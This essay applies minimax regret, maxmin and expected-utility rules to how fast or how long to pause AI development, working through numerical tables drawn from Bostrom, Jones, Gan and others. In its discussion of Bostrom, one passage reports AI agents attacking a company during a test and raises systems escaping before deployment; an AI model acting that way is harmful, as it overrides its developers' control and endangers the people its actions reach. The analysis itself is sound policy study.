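Half speed therefore brings half the expected benefit and half the expected loss, a strong assumption, since slowing down might lower the risk by more or less than half. The term in brackets is zero at the break-even probability,

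q = B/(B + L)

and welfare is the same as x(B + L)(q − p). If p is below q, full speed is best, and the regret of pace x is (1 − x)(B + L)(q − p). This is largest when p is as low as possible, at p1. If p is above q, a full pause is best, and the regret is x(B + L)(p − q), which is largest at p2.

When q lies between p1 and p2, raising the pace lowers the first regret and raises the second. As with the shares of patients in a divided population, the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

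(1 − x)(q − p1) = x(p2 − q), so x = (q − p1)/(p2 − p1)

Full speed dominates if q is above p2, and a full pause dominates if q is below p1. The next table uses invented ranges, with the benefit of 10 and the loss of 40 from the earlier examples, which make q 20 percent.

| Range for p | Largest regret of a full pause | Largest regret of full speed | Minimax-regret pace | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
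| 1 to 10% | 9.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 40% | 7.5 | 10 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 0 to 100% | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 8 |
| 25 to 60% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With a range of 5 to 40 percent, maxmin would require a full pause, because full speed is worse than pausing at 40 percent.

Allowing an intermediate pace also makes the decision less sensitive to the bounds. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows that when the planner must choose between two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as Hurwicz's rule with equal weights on the best and worst outcomes. Here, the planner would compare q with the midpoint of the range. The midpoint of 5 and 40 percent is 22.5 percent, so a planner limited to full speed or a full pause would pause. If the upper bound fell to 34 percent, the midpoint would be 19.5 percent and she would switch to full speed. A planner who could choose any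 pace would only increase it from 0.43 to 0.52.

The formula treats p as a fact about the world, such as the share of comparable AI programs that would end in catastrophe. Each value of p is a state, and the planner averages over chance outcomes within it. If the coming systems are instead either safe or dangerous, with little left to chance, there are just two states, and the minimax-regret pace is 0.20 for as long as both remain possible. Narrowing the range for p from 0–100 percent to 5–40 percent would not change that pace.

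Savage's use of the rule for groups avoids this problem. If one member of a committee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and another thinks it is 40 percent, a pace of 0.43 gives each of them a regret of 4.3, judged by their own beliefs. The range then describes their disagreement, and nobody has to claim that the true chance lies inside it.

Asking people whether p is above q may also be easier than asking for either number. Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also addresses what probability of catastrophe a planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

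### What a narrower range costs

The planner can always narrow the range by assuming more, but each added assumption makes the result somewhat less credible. Dominitz and Manski recommend starting with very weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and weakening them, to see what each one contributes.

The next table does this for AI, starting from the panel's median forecast of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. The assumptions limit how far the true probability can be from that forecast, much as Dominitz and Manski limit how far people who don't answer a poll can differ from those who do.

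| Assumption | Range for p | Pace if L is 40 | Pace if L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| The forecast is right within a factor of 10 | 1 to 100% | 0.19 | 0 |
| The forecast is right within a factor of 4 | 2.5 to 40% | 0.47 | 0 |
| The forecast is right within a factor of 2 | 5 to 20% | 1 | 0 |
| The forecast is exactly right | 10% | 1 | 0 |

If L is 40, going from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 more than doubles the pace, and no existing data supports one factor over the other. Data on smaller disasters might help. The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Events of that size may happen often enough to show whether the forecasters tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. But someone who is good at predicting cyberattacks may still be wrong about extinction, so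 the planner would need another assumption to link accuracy on smaller disasters to accuracy on extinction.

Some models of AI policy use a single estimate of the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies when two rival states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence, and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys that it acknowledges are very uncertain. At 15 percent, if a pause removed all the risk and there were no rival, full speed would be better as long as L was less than about 5.7 times B. With L at 40 and B at 10, the planner would therefore continue at full speed, and the table of results would not show that the risk could also be 5 or 40 percent.

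Dominitz and Manski's account of how to choose a list of states applies here, although they wrote about machine intelligence and missing data rather than pausing AI. They warn against incredible certitude and against the opposite error, nihilism, which means ignoring credible evidence and keeping states that it rules out. An option that would be dominated without those states then stays under consideration.

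A planner who sets p, the probability of catastrophe at full speed, at exactly 15 percent risks incredible certitude, meaning more certainty than the evidence supports. Allowing any value from 0 to 100 percent could be nihilism, though Dominitz and Manski add that making no assumptions isn't nihilistic when people understand very little about the process involved. That may be true of AI systems much more capable than today's. Still, someone who includes 100 percent has to believe that catastrophe could be certain at full speed, whatever precautions developers took, and that nothing learned from existing systems counts against this.

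### When the catastrophe is extinction

The last column of the table above is almost all zeros because L is 100 times B. As L grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero, and at some point it falls below any positive lower bound on the risk. The planner then pauses completely. This happens when

L ≥ B(1 − p1)/p1

L has to be 19 times B with a lower bound of 5 percent, and 99 times B with a lower bound of 1 percent. Even at 0.08 percent, the panel's figure for 2030 if progress is slow, an L of about 1,250 times B is enough. The next table keeps B at 10.

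| Loss, L | Break-even probability | Pace if p is 5 to 40% | Pace if p is 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 190 | 5% | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0 | Below 0.001 |

A lower bound of zero prevents a full pause in theory, but the last column shows that this makes little practical difference once the loss is very large.

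Minimax regret is the last of the three rules to require a full pause, so it is not unusually cautious here. With a risk range of 5 to 40 percent, maxmin requires a full pause once L reaches 15, and an expected-utility planner who puts the risk at 20 percent pauses once L passes 40. Minimax regret requires a full pause only at 190, although it has slowed development a great deal by then. All three rules multiply a probability by a loss, so a large enough loss will outweigh any fixed benefit.

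One reply is that welfare has limits. Suppose extinction counts as 0, the best possible future as 1, and a world that pauses as v. Then B is 1 − v and L is v, so the break-even probability is 1 − v. With a range of 5 to 40 percent, the planner pauses completely if a paused world is at least 95 percent as good as the best future, and continues at full speed if it is at most 60 percent as good. A limit on welfare therefore shifts the disagreement from how bad extinction is to how good a paused world is. If a pause only postponed the best future by a few years, v might be very close to 1.

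### Counting only people now alive

L is also much smaller if the planner leaves out future generations. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If full speed gave each of them 10 more years, the benefit would be 10 and the loss from extinction 40, the same numbers as in the running example. With a risk range of 5 to 40 percent, the pace would again be 0.43.

The 10 years match the difference in US life expectancy between the slow and rapid forecasts. But those forecasts are for a rich country in 2100, when most people alive today will be dead. If the average gain were only 2 years, the break-even probability would fall to 4.8 percent and the planner would pause completely. However, the panel's definition of catastrophe only requires 10 percent of people to die. In a catastrophe of that size, people would lose an average of 4 years each. With a gain of 10 years, the break-even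 probability would then be 71 percent, and the planner would continue at full speed.

What the planner measures matters as much as whom she counts. The same experts expected average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advanced. If rapid progress raised it from 5.5 to 5.6, and the planner scored extinction as 0, the break-even probability would be 1.8 percent. She would then pause for the same range of risks, even though she still counted only people now alive. Some people will take this as a reason to doubt that life satisfaction captures the value of a longer life.

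Leaving out future people is also controversial. Counting them raises L enormously, but it raises B much less if a pause would only delay the benefits they receive.

### When pausing has its own risks

The comparison so far assumes that pausing carries no risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that less careful developers would continue, so that a pause prevents at most a share e of the risk. At the top of the 5 to 40 percent range, full speed has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and a pause prevents an expected loss of at most e × 0.4 × 40 = 16e. Full speed is therefore better throughout the range if a pause can prevent no more than 37.5 percent of the risk. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 40, that limit drops to 1.5 percent. Someone who thinks extinction is that bad cannot defend full speed just by saying that some developers would ignore a pause.

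It is a stronger objection that a pause might cause catastrophes, for instance by letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first, as Amodei fears, or by delaying defenses against a pandemic. Let r be the probability of a catastrophe during a pause, and suppose that it would be just as bad as one caused by continuing. Full speed is then better whenever

p < (B + rL)/(B + L)

As L grows, the right-hand side now approaches r instead of zero, so for an extinction-sized loss the planner only has to ask whether continuing or pausing is more likely to end in extinction.

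Suppose that p is between 5 and 40 percent and r is between 0 and 10 percent. A pause is 5 percentage points more dangerous than full speed in the state most favorable to continuing, and full speed is 40 points more dangerous than a pause in the least favorable state. If L is 1,000, the minimax-regret pace is 0.13 instead of 0, and it stays above 5/45, or 0.11, however large L becomes. A very large loss therefore doesn't force a full pause unless the planner can rule out that pausing is more dangerous than continuing.

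The panel's forecasts give no sign that the experts expect rapid AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of one from AI. If it is slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent, which the typical expert considers roughly 30 percent of the total. Both cases leave about 5 percentage points for other causes, although subtracting medians is only approximate.

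These forecasts cover the case where progress is slow everywhere. They are much less informative about r when a single company or country pauses while its rivals continue, which is when a pause is most plausibly dangerous.

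## A fixed pause or a slower pace

Some people who want to slow AI down have asked for a complete pause, either for a fixed period or until AI is demonstrably safe, while others have asked for slower progress without a pause. Minimax regret can favor any of these, depending on how the danger changes with the speed of development and how much safer AI becomes while developers wait.

### What people have proposed

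In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Roussel and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei and Altman did not sign. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Other critics, such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored misuse of existing AI.

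In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the tools to slow down, but did not say when or by how much. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a reader who interprets pausing as stepping on the brakes and pacing as not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that governments first define a threshold at which automated AI research would pose severe risks, and slow companies down only if they cross it.

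Amodei wants to gain his extra year or two by improving models more slowly rather than by halting training. He would start by placing outside evaluators in each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

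The developers' own pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. Anthropic has postponed its next model until at least January.

The most detailed proposals are in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, suggests four instruments for the US government:

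- A temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish.
- An age limit on the models that help with AI research, which might have to be at least nine months old.
- A limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

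The group considers the pause the easiest option to impose, and the risk limit the best option if the government has time to prepare and implements it competently. All its members would slow development aggressively once AI can replace a company's human programmers, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to do so now.

Their scenario for an international agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, goes much further. According to the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in this scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under the plan, a development that might otherwise take a single year would take perhaps a decade.

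*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's second essay, argues on behalf of the same group that a year or two would not be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If China refuses and is determined to race, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing.

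### Everyone shares one catastrophe

Splitting the community in the X-pox example protected half of it, but running AI development at half speed does not protect half the population, because an AI catastrophe could reach everyone. A slower pace reduces the largest regret only if it makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe, so the planner needs to know how pace affects the danger.

Suppose AI is either safe or dangerous. If it is safe, development at pace x brings a gain of 10x, so the regret is 10(1 − x). If it is dangerous, a full pause would have avoided the loss, so the regret equals the loss. The table shows, with invented numbers, four ways the loss might depend on the pace.

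| How danger responds to pace | Loss at pace x | Loss at half speed | Minimax-regret pace | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 40x | 20 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| Slowly at first, then steeply | 40x² | 10 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Steeply at first, then levelling off | 40(1 − e^(−2x)) | 25.3 | 0.12 | 8.8 |
| All at once | 40 at any pace above 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

For the squared loss, the two regrets are equal when 40x² = 10(1 − x), which gives x = (√17 − 1)/8, or about 0.39. If any frontier work brings the full loss, every pace above zero has a maximum regret of 40. The planner then pauses completely and accepts a regret of 10 if AI was safe.

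Each of these patterns is plausible. Danger might rise slowly at first if developers working slowly can fix one model's problems before they build the next. It might rise steeply and then level off if most of the harm comes from a few early systems, such as the first that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. It would arrive all at once if a single uncontrolled system is enough to cause the catastrophe and even slow development would produce one.

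Maxmin calls for a full pause in all four cases, but expected utility can also favor an intermediate pace. With the squared loss, a planner who puts the probability of danger at 20 percent advances at half speed, and she chooses full speed only if the probability is below about 11 percent. With the proportional loss or the loss that levels off, she chooses either full speed or a full pause. So when faster development is disproportionately dangerous, a planner can justify slowing down without minimax regret, as with partial emissions cuts.

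When danger levels off, tossing a weighted coin is a better hedge than the slower pace. A coin with a 22 percent chance of full speed and a 78 percent chance of a full pause gives an expected regret of about 7.8 in either state, compared with 8.8 at a pace of 0.12. When danger arrives all at once, a coin with a 20 percent chance of full speed lowers the largest expected regret from 10 to 8. But as in X-pox, these figures are averages taken before the toss, and the coin gives no protection afterwards.

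She is also unlikely to know which pattern is right. If she lists all four as possible states, the all-at-once pattern gives the highest loss at every pace below full speed, so she pauses completely. If she can rule that pattern out, the one that levels off determines her choice, and she sets the pace at 0.12. One pessimistic assumption about how danger changes with speed can therefore determine the answer, even if everyone agrees on the gain of 10 and the loss of 40.

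In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof relies on the same distinction. He recommends a hard cap on the computing power that companies use for research, to guard against risks that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and a progressive tax below the cap for risks that grow smoothly with capability. A cap is most useful if regulators know roughly where the sudden danger begins.

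### Reaching the same capabilities later

In the examples above, a slower pace means less development within a given period. Developers may instead build the same systems over a longer time. In that case, slowing down can increase the total danger.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains why by dividing the hazard into two parts. The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened before. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates while the model is in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Spreading the same advance over more months therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

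For example, suppose that at full speed it takes 18 months to reach a given level of capability. Operating the models adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard each month, and the training steps add 0.30 in total. The cumulative hazard is then 0.48, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38 percent. At half speed, reaching the same level takes 36 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.66 and the probability rises to 48 percent. But if the slower pace allows safety research that halves all the hazards, the probability falls to 28 percent.

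The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed limit on research computing adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. A nine-month age limit on research models fits that preference better because it slows progress more at high levels of capability.

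### How long a pause should last

Now suppose the planner pauses completely for T years and then lets development resume. Each year of waiting costs 1 in delayed benefits. The expected loss from a catastrophe is 10 if development resumes immediately, and it falls at a yearly rate a while she waits:

total cost = 10e^(−aT) + T

She doesn't know a. It might be 0, in which case waiting makes AI no safer, or 0.5, in which case each year of waiting removes about 39 percent of the remaining loss.

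If she knew that a was 0, she would not pause. If she knew that a was 0.5, she would pause until the reduction in loss from waiting a little longer equalled the loss from the added delay. This happens when 5e^(−0.5T) = 1, after about 3.2 years, when the total loss is about 5.2. The regret of a pause of T years is therefore T if a is 0, and 10e^(−0.5T) + T − 5.2 if a is 0.5. The two regrets are equal at about 1.3 years.

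| Length of pause | Total cost if a is 0 | Total cost if a is 0.5 | Regret if a is 0 | Regret if a is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maxmin) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 10.5 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.3 years (minimax regret) | 11.3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.8 years (even odds) | 11.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 3.2 years | 13.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

With these numbers, the six-month pause that people asked for in 2023 is too short under minimax regret. An expected-utility planner who thinks the two values of a are equally likely waits even longer, 1.8 years, because she loses little if waiting turns out to be useless.

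Maxmin required a full pause in all four examples of danger and pace, but here it rules out any pause. The planner is now uncertain about whether a pause works, and for a pause of any length, the worst state is the one in which it doesn't. Waiting doesn't reduce the expected loss of 10 in that state and only adds to it. Whether maxmin supports a pause therefore depends on which uncertainty the planner includes in the list of states.

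The minimax-regret pause remains about 1.3 years even if a could be any number from zero upwards. If safety research is very fast, a short pause is enough, so a planner who stops waiting after 1.3 years does not miss much. The expected loss without a pause has a larger effect. If it were 100 instead of 10, the minimax-regret pause would be about 4.6 years, while the maxmin pause would still be zero.

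### Bostrom's case for short delays

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), is the most detailed expected-utility analysis of this choice. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If its launch goes well, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Under these assumptions, launching now is better than never launching as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

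Waiting lowers the risk at a constant rate but leaves people dying in the meantime. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the initial risk and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, the best delay is

t = (1/r) ln[ p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of the delays reported in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

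| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come from moderate or slow safety progress combined with a high initial risk. If progress is very slow, waiting gains too little, and if it is very fast, developers soon finish the job. (The paper also gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 percent and a yearly fall of 1 percent, but its own formula gives 31.4.)

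In Bostrom's model, the planner knows how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose instead that the planner knows the initial risk is 50 percent, but not whether it falls by 10 percent a year or does not fall at all. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls and zero if it does not. The planner would wait about 3.8 years under minimax regret and 5.6 years under expected utility with even odds. Under maxmin, the planner would launch immediately, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, for the same reason that maxmin ruled out the pause above.

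His results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk of an immediate launch would fall from 97 to 33 percent. The results also depend on how much people value life centuries from now. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

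A commenter in the online exchange *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"* objected to how much risk remains at the recommended launch time. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, that time comes when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies, which the commenter found horrifying. Bostrom leaves out future generations and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so the disagreement is mostly about whose interests to count.

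Bostrom also considers when to wait, and summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the actual system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

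This advice relies on the assumption that the catastrophe can happen only at launch. It leaves out what Gan calls the step hazard of training the system. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a test, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. If a system can escape before anyone deploys it, the planner needs to slow down earlier than Bostrom suggests.

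He argues more convincingly that the planner should not set a launch date in advance. When he adds imperfect safety tests to the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the best policy is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. The expected wait is then 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent, whereas a fixed pause would be the same length in both cases.

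### When rivals continue

A country that pauses alone may gain little safety if its rivals continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because a US pause would also slow Chinese companies, which learn a lot from American models.

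In the pause-length example, suppose the planner knows that a rival will catch up after one year and that waiting longer achieves nothing. If safety research works, the best pause is one year instead of 3.2, and the minimax-regret pause falls from 1.3 years to about eight months. If she is unsure whether the rival will continue, the minimax-regret pause stays at 1.3 years, because her list of possible states already includes one in which the pause is useless.

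A long pause may also do harm. If it lets the rival take the lead, and that adds a loss of 5, the planner pauses for exactly one year, because any longer pause could bring a regret of 5 or more. A badly enforced pause might increase the danger from the start, for instance by driving work into secret or less careful laboratories. If the expected loss could grow by about 10 percent a year during the pause instead of staying at 10, the minimax-regret pause would be a little over 11 months. The rule still favors a pause in this case because an effective one could prevent so much loss.

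Rivals might also decide to pause. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause for safety. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. In the harshest version, a state that loses to its rival gets 0, and both states get −C if the superintelligence is uncontrolled. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. If the states are equally capable, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

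When there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Each state races even if the other pauses when C is below about 1.6, and pauses even if the other races when C is above about 8.9. Between these values, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so either a mutual pause or a race can last. The argument that a moratorium is always against a country's interest therefore holds only if losing control of AI would not be much worse than losing the race.

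We can treat the rival's choice as an unknown state and apply the rules from earlier sections. This table shows one state's payoffs when C is 4.

| Choice | Rival pauses | Rival races | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.13 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.30 |

Minimax regret favors pausing here, as it does whenever C is above about 2.9, while maxmin favors racing until C reaches 8.9. For a state afraid of being the only one to pause, maxmin is the more dangerous rule, because two states that both follow it will race even though both would be better off if both paused. But a rival may respond to what the first state does, and if a pause encourages the rival to pause as well, the case for pausing is stronger than it appears in the table.

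The model also implies that inspectors would most need to watch a state that is far behind. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader would then pause even if its rival raced, as long as losing control had any cost. If the leader paused, the rival would race unless C were above about 3.9, because taking risks is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues do not model inspections or the option of continuing with more attention to safety, which they suggest might be best in some cases.

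Governments show little sign of coordinating a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement, which would keep a coordinated slowdown possible.

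Bostrom thinks the type of pause affects how it is likely to fail. If a leading company pauses by using up its lead, the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which may take only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may exempt military projects, which would move AI development out of public view. A strictly enforced international ban avoids these problems but could become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere and there might always seem to be a good enough reason for delay.

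If companies keep making chips and better algorithms during an international pause, AI could also advance explosively when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project worries about this, and in its Plan A the parties agree on a way to destroy computing power if the agreement collapses. A planner who includes such a collapse among the possible states of the world should compare a long pause with both full speed and a shorter pause that is more likely to hold.

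### Whether different approaches protect anyone

If laboratories and countries advance at different speeds, the world may still not be diversified in Manski's sense, because a catastrophe caused by any one of them could reach all the others.

Suppose two equally large countries each produce half of the gain from AI, and full-speed development in either could cause the whole loss of 40. If both pause, the largest regret is 10. If only one pauses, it is 40, the same as if both had continued. Their average pace is then half of full speed, but the pausing country has given up its share of the benefits without protecting itself from the loss.

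More laboratories can mean more danger. If each of four laboratories has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 18.5 percent. If all four would fail together for the same reason, the chance is 5 percent. Independent risks help an investor, who can survive the failure of one company, but they make a global catastrophe more likely because one laboratory's failure is enough to cause it.

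Safety research differs from the X-pox case, where an even split saved only half the community, because one success can protect everyone. Suppose one of two safety methods works and nobody knows which. If half the available effort is enough to develop either method, researchers who divide their effort evenly will find the one that works, and every developer can then use it. But if each method needs more than half the effort, dividing it evenly produces neither.

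A portfolio of safety methods therefore provides real diversification only if the methods do not share the same weakness, each receives enough resources to succeed, and developers adopt whatever works. The AI Futures Project's requirement that companies publish their safety research would help with adoption, though a company could still reject a safer method as too slow or expensive. A single developer that ignores the safer method could cause the catastrophe.

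Differences in pace between countries offer some protection against harms that stay within national borders. A country that adopts AI slowly can learn from job losses or public service failures elsewhere and avoid some of them.

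## Economic growth against extinction risk when the hazard is unknown

A planner can also choose how long to run advanced AI before stopping it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies this choice for an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. The figures below come from this version, although a journal published a later one as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

### When to stop

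Jones assumes that consumption grows at a rate g while AI runs and stays constant afterwards. Each year of running it also carries a hazard h of human extinction. If today's consumption is 1, then after T years it is c = e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−hT). To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, when society chooses T. Extinction counts as 0, so expected welfare is

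W(T) = e^(−hT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply everything by the same amount, so they don't affect the choice.

Running AI a little longer risks losing u(c) at a rate h. It also raises consumption at a rate g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal:

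u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. This value rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when it reaches g/h.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by *relative risk aversion*. If it is 1, utility is u(c) = 6 + ln c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If it is 2, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become. The table gives Jones's results for growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year.

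| Relative risk aversion | Years of running AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The formula reproduces these figures. With logarithmic utility, for example, the value of a year of life has to rise from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years at 0.1 a year. If the hazard is 2 percent, g/h is only 5, which is below the initial value of 6, so the planner never starts.

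This last result holds for people who consume as much as the average American. If relative risk aversion is 2, anyone who consumes less than 86 percent of that amount would want to run AI for a while even at a 2 percent hazard. Most of the world's population consumes less than that. Jones notes more generally that poorer people would be more willing to gamble.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently, at a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality may also halve. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

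| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a relative risk aversion of 2, halving mortality is worth far more than infinite wealth. If m is the mortality rate and future welfare loses a further 1 percent of its weight each year, total welfare is proportional to

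7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

This is 325 without AI, 341.7 if AI only speeds up growth, and 458.0 if it also halves mortality. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent, if AI only speeds up growth, and 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0 percent, if it also halves mortality.

A planner may not know whether AI would lengthen lives. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent and mortality does not fall, adopting AI yields 307.5 and has a regret of 17.5. At the same risk, if mortality halves, adopting AI yields 412.2, so rejecting it has a regret of 87.2. Minimax regret therefore favors adoption, as it does until the risk reaches about 19 percent. Maxmin favors adoption only up to 4.9 percent, because it compares the options by their worst cases, and the worst case for adoption is that mortality does not fall.

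Caring more about the future can make the planner accept either more or less extinction risk, depending on what AI provides. When Jones lowers the rate at which the planner discounts the future, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings only infinite consumption, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI also halves mortality. He explains this with a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long each of them lives. A planner who values all lives equally would then accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. But this assumes that rejecting AI means never having it, whereas a pause might only delay the longer lives.

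### Two possible hazards

Jones calls his hazards of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". Suppose the planner knows only that the hazard is either 0.5 or 2 percent a year, with growth still at 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, welfare from running AI for T years at hazard h is e^(−hT) × (6 + 0.1T). She would run AI for 140 years if she knew the hazard was 0.5 percent, and not at all if she knew it was 2 percent. The next table shows her welfare for several choices of T.

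| Years of running AI | Welfare if hazard is 0.5% | Welfare if hazard is 2% | Regret if hazard is 0.5% | Regret if hazard is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maxmin) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 34 (even odds) | 7.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
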